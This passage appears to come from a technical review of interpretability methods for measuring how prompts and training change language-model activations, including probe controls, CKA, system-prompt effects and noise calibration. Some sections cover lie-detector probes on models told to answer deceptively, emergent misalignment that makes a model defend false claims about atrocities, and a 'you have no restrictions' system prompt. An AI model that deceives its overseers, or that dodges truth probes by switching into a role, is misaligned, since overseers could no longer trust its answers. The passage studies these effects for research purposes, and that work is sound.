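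A refitted probe may also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In the control version of a part-of-speech task, every word gets a random label, so "ran" might always be labelled a preposition. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

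On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network, which is the more flexible probe, was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising.

Two sets of activations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Similarly, a prompt that made individual words easier to identify could raise a refitted probe's accuracy without making the property any clearer. A researcher comparing two runs should therefore train control probes on both.

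*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity for favouring probes that are bad at memorising, and argues that more complex probes give a better picture of what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. These are good reasons not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, but checking for memorisation is still necessary.

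The best control preserves whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed states along a chain of reasoning. The probes could have done this partly by using each state's position in the chain, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

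### Information available and information used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations. To find out whether a model uses that information, researchers have to remove or change it and observe the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations.

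| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could easily read both properties, but only removing part of speech did much damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removing the property.

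Even when a probe is right about a property that the model uses, it can rely mostly on features that matter little to the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model followed instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank features in two ways, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's true/false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

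Conversely, a state may affect the output even if both the frozen and the refitted probe fail. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that patching certain middle-layer states changed the count, even though probes could read little from them.

### Factuality over a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, found the most dramatic change in a frozen probe's readings. They asked yes-or-no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They trained a linear probe on the answer-token states for 90 percent of these questions to predict whether the answer was factual, and kept the other 10 percent for testing.

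Lampinen and colleagues' first probe, trained on questions with no preceding text, failed a simple control. When they added a short "opposite day" prompt with two wrong answers as examples, the margins for held-out questions reversed, so the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They suspected that the probe was detecting which answer the model treated as appropriate, which was usually also the factual one. For their main results, they therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always using the real facts as labels.

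They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both cases, the margins again became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed positive for general facts. Gemma's own answers showed a similar pattern, as the percentages of correct answers here show.

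| Questions | Nothing before | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, since one of the questions is whether the model has subjective experience. The chakras conversation is therefore a clearer test.

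This pattern resembles change B if the first question is a general fact and the second is a question on the topic. The margin is positive for the general fact and negative for the topic question, so neither a shift common to all states nor a reflection of all of them can explain the pattern. A negative margin means that the probe's direction still distinguishes true from false answers on average, but with the sign reversed. Lampinen and colleagues don't report probes refitted on the topic questions after the conversations, which would have shown how much of the distinction was still readable.

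Several variations produced informative differences:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margins reversed in much the same way.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margins swung back and forth as the model took each side.
- After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margins part of the way back.
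- When the model's reply was a story, the effect was much weaker. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margins very little, and one about a language model becoming conscious changed them somewhat more.

The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B and mostly absent in the 4B model. Opposite day also reversed the margins in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the main test had no reliable baseline. The researchers used only a few conversations because each one needed its own set of questions.

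In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the state just before the answer along a direction that normally made the model say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no" to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, the steering worked as usual. This shows that an intervention's effect can reverse in a new context, but it doesn't show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers, because the researchers had read that direction at a later token.

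### Changed truth, a role, or a faulty probe

The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true, since the model's answers and the probe's scores reversed together and the probe had passed the opposite-day control. But the reversals were easily undone, which would be surprising if the model's stored representation of the facts had changed.

Sturgeon and colleagues found a deeper change in emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many topics. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training moved false claims about historical atrocities 28 percent of the distance from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. The misaligned model also defended its false claims 56 percent of the time when challenged. When they instead trained the model to speak as historical figures, false claims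 from the figures' own eras moved only 5 percent of the distance, and the model defended them 14 percent of the time. They used refitted probes because the truth direction had rotated in the misaligned model. Frozen probes gave an equal or larger shift.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second interpretation, that the model adopts a role and its representations change to match. This fits the results from the argument between two copies, where the margins changed with the speaker, and from the stories, where the model had only written about a character. It also explains why a conversation written by another model has much the same effect as one written by Gemma.

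However, playing a role does not reverse every truth probe. Sturgeon and colleagues also used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures, and the model adopted the right identity in every test. The probe's scores rose somewhat for false claims that the figure would have believed, relative to other false claims, but did not reach the range of true statements. A long conversation may change a model more than a system prompt does, or the probes in the two studies may measure different properties.

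A third possibility is that the probe never tracked truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Half of the answers were given in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed, especially when true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. The researchers then built three datasets in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted the character's private belief, or broke a formatting instruction. Every existing probe failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and best separated true from false answers in the role-play data.

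This suggests that a model can keep a readable distinction between true and false while it plays a role, even when many truth probes fail to detect it. The opposite-day control rules out a probe that only follows an instruction to answer wrongly, but not one that follows what the current character would believe or which answer is more likely. After the model has praised chakras for several turns, a false answer about them is probably both what the character would believe and the more likely answer, so either kind of probe would produce a negative margin.

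The second and third readings are compatible, because a conversation could change the model's role while the probe tracks what that role would assert. Together they explain the results better than a change in what the model represents as true. Training a probe on general and topic questions, with and without conversations, and applying it to new topics and new conversations would test this directly. If its margins stayed positive, the model would still be representing the truth, and the original probe would have been measuring something else.

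## Where the measures disagree about the same change

The table below compares the two changes in the small example on each of the main measures. Change A adds (0, 3) to all four states, and change B swaps the states of inputs 3 and 4.

| Measure | Change A | Change B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean relative displacement | 0.77 | 0.32 | A |
| Mean cosine drift | 0.21 | 0.10 | A |
| Mean KL, baseline to changed | 0.76 | 0.23 | A |
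| Rise in mean Mahalanobis distance | 1.8 | 0 | A |
| One minus CKA | 0 | 0.50 | B |
| Fall in accuracy, frozen probe | 50 points | 50 points | equal |
| Fall in accuracy, refitted linear probe | 0 points | 25 points | B |

Each disagreement arises because one measure includes something that another leaves out. Relative displacement, cosine drift and KL include movement that all the inputs share. Change A consists entirely of such movement, and it is larger than any movement in B. CKA and the refitted probe adjust for a common shift, so neither detects A. The frozen probe gives the two changes the same score because two states cross its boundary under each. Mahalanobis distance doesn't detect B, which only swaps two ordinary states.

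Measures can also give the same ranking without measuring the same thing. If change A added (0, 0.9) instead of (0, 3), B would be the larger change by every measure in the table except Mahalanobis distance. A's mean relative displacement would be 0.23 and its mean KL 0.08, and no state would cross the frozen probe's boundary. CKA would rank the changes the same way as displacement and KL only because the shift is short.

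### Different rates of growth

Cosine drift, one minus CKA and KL all grow roughly with the square of a small displacement, while relative displacement grows in proportion to it. The same threshold therefore corresponds to very different amounts of movement depending on the measure. If an activation keeps its length, a cosine drift of 0.05 corresponds to a relative displacement of 0.32, or 32 percent of that length.

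Squaring doesn't change which of two movements is larger for a single input, but it can change which average is larger over many inputs. Suppose one prompt turns all 100 states in a sample, moving each by 10 percent of its length. Another turns 10 of the states, moving each by 60 percent, and leaves the other 90 unchanged. The mean relative displacement is larger for the first prompt (0.10 against 0.06), but the mean cosine drift is larger for the second (0.018 against 0.005). Taking the root mean square of the relative displacements instead gives 0.10 for the first and 0.19 for the second, the same order as cosine drift. Some disagreements between measures therefore come from how much weight each gives to a few large movements.

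### System prompts in 17 models

System prompts are instructions that developers place before a user's first message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how these prompts affect the states of 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 prompts, four in each of five categories, and ran each with 100 general queries. At every layer, they calculated linear CKA between the states of a query's tokens with and without the system prompt, then averaged over the queries. They define penetration depth as the share of layers where this average is below 0.95. The table gives the mean penetration depth for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

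| Category | Example of an instruction | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | act as a grumpy old man who hates technology | 50.3% |
| Format | answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | act as a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | refuse requests related to violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | respond to the user | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. Larger models also had higher penetration for persona prompts than for safety prompts, with 81.5 percent versus 9.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. Penetration varied widely between models, averaging 3.6 percent across all prompts in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 68.8 percent in OLMo 2 7B. One of the four "safety" prompts tells the model that it has no restrictions, yet its CKA scores followed almost the same pattern across layers as those of the three restrictive prompts, with an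 average correlation of 0.997.

When Usama and Chang compared CKA with other measures, it had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which they describe as near-perfect agreement between two geometrically distinct measures. But both measures ignore rotations and, because they centre the states, any shift common to all of them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also shows that high linear CKA implies high Procrustes similarity. The agreement therefore provides little independent confirmation.

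The correlation between CKA and cosine was only 0.03, so CKA barely predicted how much the system prompts turned the states. Usama and Chang expected the low correlation because the cosine doesn't measure relations among tokens. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that a rotation common to all tokens leaves CKA near 1 however far the cosine falls, which could explain part of the disagreement. A common shift would also lower the cosine without affecting CKA, while a few very large coordinates could keep the cosine high whatever else changed. Dividing the squared displacement into shift, rotation and remainder would help separate these explanations.

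As a third measure, Usama and Chang trained a linear probe at each layer to identify a prompt's category from the displacement the prompt caused. Across the 14 smaller models, the probe's accuracy averaged 97.8 percent, compared with 21 percent for guessing. It was above 85 percent at every layer, even those where CKA barely changed.

They used two further tests to connect CKA with behaviour. In the first, they measured how much each model's answers varied between prompts, using a score for overlapping word sequences. Models with greater average penetration gave more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761 across the 17 models, or 0.645 without the format prompts. In the second, they ran each model with a system prompt on ten coding queries and patched in activations from the run without the prompt. They did this at the five layers with the lowest CKA and, separately, at the five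 with the highest. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers changed the proportion of code in the output more than patching the high-CKA layers did.

### Whether models act on safety prompts

Usama and Chang conclude that models read safety prompts but do not deeply act on them, and offer this as an explanation for why jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safety rules, keep working. Their measurements don't establish this, mainly because the queries were harmless. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking gives a model no reason to change its answer to a general knowledge question, whereas a persona or format instruction applies to every query. We would therefore expect low penetration on harmless queries even if a model followed its safety prompt perfectly.

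CKA could also miss the effect on harmful queries. If a safety prompt adds the same vector to the state of every token in a query, as change A does to the four inputs, CKA stays at 1, even though a probe can detect the vector perfectly. Usama and Chang cite evidence that a single direction in the activations controls refusal, and suggest that safety prompts work by moving states along it. This could change the output substantially while leaving CKA almost unchanged.

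*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) found movement of roughly this kind. It compared the top-layer state at the last input token for harmful and harmless queries, with and without three safety prompts. Different safety prompts moved the states in similar directions, usually with a component towards more refusal, which was especially clear for harmful queries. If the rows of the CKA matrix were separate queries, centring the states would remove much of this shared movement. Usama and Chang's rows are the tokens of one query, so centring would remove the movement only to the extent that the tokens move together, which the earlier study did not measure.

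Short queries make high CKA scores even less informative. The approximation for unrelated random states gives an expected CKA of 0.99 for a 15-token query in Gemma 2 2B, which is above the threshold of 0.95. If the effective dimension is 50, the expected score is still 0.76. This bias affects every prompt category, so it doesn't explain why personas scored lower than safety prompts. But because of it, a score of 0.96 cannot show that the relations among a query's tokens have survived. Usama and Chang justify their threshold by comparing it with scores for identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average, not the 300 they give, and the comparison doesn't address the high scores that unrelated states can produce.

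The probe result is also weaker than it looks. Usama and Chang cross-validated the probe on 1,900 displacements, one for each combination of 100 queries and 19 prompts, and report no test on prompts left out of training. If the same prompts appeared in both the training and test folds, the probe could have learned to recognise the 19 prompts and their categories. The permissive prompt makes this more plausible, because the probe had to put "you have no restrictions" in the same category as instructions to refuse. A stricter test would train the probe on some prompts in each category and test it on the others. Even a probe that passed this test could be detecting a displacement far too small to affect the output.

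CKA falls at the same layers under restrictive and permissive prompts, but this doesn't establish Usama and Chang's claim that the prompts use identical pathways. For small movements, a set of centred displacements E and its opposite −E lower CKA by about the same amount, because the drop depends on the square of the movement. Two prompts that pushed every token's state in opposite directions could therefore have matching CKA profiles. Comparing the displacements directly, for instance by their cosine at each layer, would distinguish opposite movements from similar ones.

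The tests of behaviour don't supply the missing evidence. The correlation of 0.761 is across models, so it doesn't show that the prompts with the lowest CKA have the greatest effect within one model. In the patching test, the low-CKA layers were by definition those where the prompt had changed the relations among states most, so restoring the baseline there undid a larger change. Depth may also have contributed, because CKA fell most steeply in the last 6 percent of the network in several model families. After a patch at an early layer, later layers can still attend to the system prompt and recover its influence, but few layers remain to do this after a patch near the end. The coding queries also tested output format rather than refusal.

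Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested behaviour on requests where a safety prompt should matter. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight types of system prompt. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones, they define

discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)),

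where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily overall.

All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritised refusing than under prompts that prioritised answering. The average criterion was 0.30 under the refusing prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe ones from about 4 to 7 percent. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′.

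Models therefore act on such prompts, mostly by becoming more likely to refuse any request. A constant shift along a refusal direction would produce this pattern, because it makes every request more likely to be refused without better separating safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured only outputs, so their result doesn't show that the internal change takes this form. But it counts against the idea that a prompt with little effect on CKA has little effect on the model.

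### Noise that increases step by step

Measures agree much better when the changes differ mainly in strength. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, disturbed 15 language models by adding random noise, storing their weights with fewer bits, and making small changes to the weights. Raju then compared how well CKA, Procrustes distance and a measure called Shesha predicted lost accuracy on a sentiment task. Shesha is a form of RSA that takes the cosine distances between all pairs of inputs in each run and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The rank correlations with lost accuracy were 0.912 for CKA, 0.903 for Procrustes distance and 0.915 for Shesha. In a similar test with noise on 26 models that produce sentence representations, all three correlations were between 0.92 and 0.94.

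This test is easy to pass. Accuracy falls as noise increases, so any measure that rises steadily with noise will have a high rank correlation with the loss of accuracy. All three measures rise with noise, but at different rates. In the sentence models, doubling the noise level from 0.04 to 0.08 doubled the Procrustes score, from 0.061 to 0.122, and quadrupled one minus CKA, from 0.006 to 0.024.

These rates help explain why Raju found that Procrustes distance raised too many false alarms. When the weight changes had lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, it raised an alarm in about 40 percent of cases, compared with about 7 percent for Shesha. Raju attributes this to small disturbances adding up over many minor components. But a score that grows in proportion to a small change will also cross a fixed threshold sooner than one that grows with its square. Across all possible thresholds, the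 measures had almost equal AUROCs (0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA), so most of the difference in false alarms seems to come from where the thresholds were set.

In the same study, the measures disagree more clearly about changes that differ in kind. Raju compared 23 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Shesha showed a larger change in Llama 3.2 1B (34.9 percent) than in the 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model (10.3 percent), while CKA showed a smaller one (6.7 percent against 8.6 percent). Across all 23 models, the published scores for the two measures have a rank correlation of about 0.76.

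CKA may show a smaller change than cosine distances between inputs because it emphasises the largest components, as Raju mentions. The gap may also arise because a shift common to all inputs changes the cosines between them unless the researcher centres the states first. Raju also suggests that CKA underestimates the change because it ignores rotation, but that can't explain the disagreement here, since rotation doesn't change the cosine distances either.

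### Three ways to update one model

Wu found a disagreement between the measures that can be checked against the model's answers. Wu trained a 48-layer Qwen model on seven tasks in sequence, each inflecting words in a different language, and compared three ways of storing what it learned. The first changed only a memory table, which the model looks up using short sequences of tokens. The second trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, on all seven tasks. The third trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model before the next task. Wu then compared the model's internal states before and after the seven tasks on 128 maths problems that were not part of the training.

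| Maths problems | Memory table | Merged adapters | Shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement, pooled | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Mean cosine drift | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| One minus CKA | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Answers that became right or wrong | 17 | 25 | 55 |
| Accuracy (55.5% before) | 53.1% | 73.4% | 25.0% |

The shared adapter caused the largest change by displacement and cosine drift, but the merged adapters caused the largest change by CKA. On 64 coding problems, all three measures gave the same order, with the shared adapter causing the largest change.

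Wu notes that CKA is unaffected by rotation and scaling, both of which affect the logits. The spread of the movements may also help explain the disagreement. With the shared adapter, the median maths problem moved by 98 percent of its original length and the 95th percentile by 105 percent, so nearly all the problems moved by similar amounts. With the merged adapters, these figures were 53 and 114 percent. Uneven movement is more likely to change the relations among inputs and so lower CKA. If the shared adapter also moved the states in similar directions, much of that movement would not affect CKA. Wu's figures don't include how much of the movement was common to all the problems, which would test this.

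The number of changed answers and the average drop in the first correct token's lead over its rivals both follow the order given by displacement. The drop was larger with the shared adapter than with the merged ones. This is weak evidence that displacement is the better guide to the output here, because the measures disagree about only one pair of methods, Wu trained each method once, and many of the changed answers reflect formatting. The grading software couldn't parse 56 answers before training, 96 with the shared adapter and 33 with the merged ones.

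Changing the measure can reverse a qualitative conclusion. In CodeLlama-7B, Mitra and Kumar examined how the similarity between solutions in Python and other programming languages depended on their relative lengths. The standardised effect of length was +0.86 with cosine and −0.37 with CKA. Python appeared to be a hub close to the other languages under cosine, but an outlier under CKA. The researchers had averaged the states over tokens for cosine but not for CKA, so the measure was not the only difference. The RV coefficient, which has the same formula as linear CKA when both use centred data, gave an effect of +0.51, so details of the calculation evidently mattered too.

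### The choice of inputs

Before attributing a disagreement to the measures, a researcher should check that both studies used comparable inputs. Wu's experiment shows that the choice of inputs can matter a lot even with a single measure. Updating the memory table caused the least displacement on maths and code, but the model forgot its earlier language tasks about as much as it did with the shared adapter. Displacement on each task's own inputs, measured from the point at which the model had learned the task, tracked forgetting much more closely. Its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.85 across 18 combinations of task and method, and 0.71 when Wu repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B.

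Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured the effect of this choice in speech models, where acoustics provides an independent standard. They tested how well each model's representations reproduced the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Trained models did better than simple descriptions of the sound spectrum, by broadly similar amounts under RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance. The advantage was 0.055 on the RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, shifted this advantage by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels had no measurable effect.

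For system prompts, the corresponding choice is between harmless and harmful queries. Usama and Chang's sample was not designed to include requests that a safety prompt instructs the model to refuse, so even a better measure than CKA would not show how the prompt affects the model's representations of those requests.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

Ding and colleagues propose a way to decide between measures that disagree. A good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that it responds little to changes that don't. Their procedure has four steps:

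1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the random starting weights.
2. Choose one as the reference, usually the one with the highest accuracy on a task.
3. For every other representation, calculate its distance from the reference and the absolute difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

They applied this to CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds directions in two sets of states along which the inputs' values correlate most strongly. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT models.

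| What varied | Accuracy to predict | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | probe, matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Starting weights and layer | probe, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Starting weights and deleted components | probe, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | sentence pairs that defeat a common shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
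| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

No measure did best on every test. Unlike CKA, PWCCA did well when components were deleted, but it was too sensitive to the starting weights. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models that differed only in their starting weights, PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Procrustes distance came close to the best measure in each of the first four tests, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a consistent baseline. No measure predicted accuracy well in the last two tests, which used ordinary sentences to predict performance on unusual ones. They suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little.

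The procedure can identify the better measure for predicting a particular behaviour, but not the better measure in general. In the first three tests, Ding and colleagues trained a new probe on each representation, so a pure shift or rotation would not have changed the probe's accuracy. If that accuracy is what the researcher wants to predict, change A in the small example has no effect, so CKA is correct to show no change and displacement overstates it. If the researcher wants to predict the output probabilities, A has a larger effect than B, and CKA does not detect it.

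A difference in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Updating the memory table in Wu's experiment left the model with only 3 fewer correct maths answers out of 128, but 17 answers had switched between right and wrong. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark of the same kind, tests measures against differences in individual predictions as well as differences in accuracy. Across three language models and two datasets, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy ranged from −0.06 to 0.66, and its correlation with the share of differing predictions ranged from −0.01 to 0.58. A measure that worked well for one model and task could therefore be useless for another.

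Ding and colleagues' procedure could be applied to safety prompts. A researcher would run one model on harmful requests under many system prompts, use the run without a system prompt as the reference, and record how much each prompt changed the log-odds of refusing. If displacement along a refusal direction correctly ranked the prompts by this change and CKA did not, the low penetration of safety prompts would be due to what CKA ignores rather than to a weak effect on the model.

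## What counts as a meaningful shift

A researcher can make four claims about a measured shift: that it is larger than measurement noise, that it is larger than the shift any added text would cause, that it affects the model's behaviour, and that it concerns the property under study. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another, so each needs its own comparison.

| Claim about the shift | Evidence it needs |
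|---|---|
| Exceeds measurement noise | repeated runs of the unchanged input |
| Exceeds the effect of any added text | a placebo prompt of the same length and form |
| Affects behaviour | a change in a chosen task, and a test that transfers or undoes the internal change |
| Concerns the property under study | a validated probe or direction, and a control that differs only in that property |

### Noise between runs

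Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding alone can change a model's answers. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under 12 combinations of graphics-processor type, number of processors and batch size. The models always chose their most likely token, so none of the variation came from random sampling. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with 1.7 points for a model of similar size that doesn't write out long reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations were effectively zero.

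One of their examples shows how small the original discrepancy can be. At the token where two runs diverged, one run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave 46.64 and 46.65 percent. The logit difference had changed by about 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so a single rounding step in a logit in that range would be enough to cause it. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.002 nats. A researcher using BF16 could not attribute a KL divergence of that size at such a token to the prompt.

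Researchers can reduce the noise by using 32-bit arithmetic or software that gives identical results regardless of how inputs are batched, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that such deterministic methods are usually slower. If they do neither, they should repeat the baseline run under varied conditions and compare the prompt's effect with the differences between repeats. If they search 26 layers for the largest displacement, they should also use the largest displacement across those 26 layers in each repeat, because the maximum of many noisy values is higher than a typical value.

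Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because the length of a displacement can't be negative and noise therefore always adds to it. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, uses an estimate that avoids this bias. Xiang placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts, measured the displacement between the two runs, and repeated this with several passages. Let δ(a, j) be the displacement of coordinate j with passage a, σ(j) that coordinate's standard deviation across passages, and d the number of coordinates. The size of the displacement common to all passages is then

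signal = average over pairs of different passages a and b of (1/d) Σ δ(a, j) δ(b, j) / σ(j)².

Noise that is independent between passages averages to zero in products of displacements from different passages, while a displacement common to the passages remains. Products of displacements from separate repeated runs would remove rounding noise in the same way.

Dividing by σ(j) also expresses the shift in units of the spread between ordinary texts. A signal of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about a tenth of a standard deviation in a typical coordinate. This unit helps us judge whether a shift is large, but it doesn't tell us the smallest shift we can detect. A shift of a hundredth of the ordinary spread can be many times larger than rounding noise, which would make it easy to detect with repeated runs.

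A split-half comparison shows how much a result depends on the choice of inputs, which repeated runs also don't show. The researcher divides the inputs at random into two halves and calculates, for example, the average displacement in each. If the two averages point in very different directions, the overall average mostly reflects which inputs happened to be in the sample.

### Choosing a cut-off

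Usama and Chang count a layer as changed when its average CKA falls below 0.95. In their split-half comparison under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cut-off is about 16 standard deviations below the average. This shows only that a change of that size is detectable, since less noise would put the cut-off more standard deviations away without making the change any more important. The cut-off also misses some changes that are much larger than the noise. A layer with a CKA of 0.96 counts as unchanged, although it is well below 0.988, which is three standard deviations below the average.

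The share of layers that count as changed depends heavily on the CKA cut-off. Across the 14 smaller models, it ranged from 0 to 54.5 percent with a cut-off of 0.90 and from 10.3 to 81.8 percent with 0.99. The order of the models hardly changed, and the ranking at each other cut-off tested had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking at a cut-off of 0.95. The method is therefore a reasonable way to rank models, but a statement such as "safety prompts change 7 percent of layers" is meaningless without the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.95, a prompt with a CKA of 0.96 at every layer would count as changing none of them, and one with 0.94 would count as changing them all. Reporting how far CKA falls at each layer avoids this problem.

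### Calibration against unrelated states

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, offers a general way to find out what score unrelated states would get. The researcher keeps the rows of one matrix in order and shuffles the rows of the other, which pairs each input's state with the state of some other input. Recomputing the score for each of, say, 200 shuffles gives a distribution for states with no relation between them. The researcher then adds the real score to the list and sorts all 201. For a 5 percent significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st value from the bottom, and the calibrated score is

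calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative,

where s is the real score and 1 the highest possible one. The p-value is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one, so it can't be lower than 1/201. When a study reports the highest score over many pairs of layers, the method also takes the highest score within each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer.

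This matters when comparing different models, because the chance level of CKA rises with the number of coordinates. Gröger and colleagues re-examined evidence that image and language models develop more similar representations as they improve. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, and they concluded that models come to agree only on local relations. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied the same calibration to a measure of which inputs are linked across the whole dataset, and found that agreement on this also increased. They argue that the distances between inputs do not converge at any scale. Calibration supplies a zero point, but what a score above zero means still depends on what the measure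 compares.

The calibrated score takes its zero point from shuffled data, which is the wrong baseline for detecting disturbance. Suppose τ is 0.30 and a prompt lowers CKA to 0.80. Every shuffled score is below 0.80, so the p-value is 1/201 and the calibrated score is 0.71. This is strong evidence that the states in the two runs are related, but that was already expected because the same model processed the same inputs. A prompt that left CKA at 0.99 would get the same p-value.

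The null hypothesis for disturbance is that the prompt changed nothing, and the comparison scores come from repeated baseline runs. If 200 comparisons between baseline runs all gave a CKA above 0.99, a score of 0.80 would also have a p-value of 1/201 in this test. It would be significantly lower than the scores of undisturbed states, though still significantly higher than those of unrelated ones.

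The two reference points are most useful together. For a 15-token query whose states have an effective dimension of 50, the expected CKA of unrelated states (the chance level) is about 0.76. A score of 0.95 is then about 20 percent of the way from the upper reference point, 0.997, to the chance level. With enough inputs to lower the chance level to 0.20, the same score would be about 6 percent of the way. Usama and Chang's cut-off therefore represents different amounts of disturbance for queries of different lengths.

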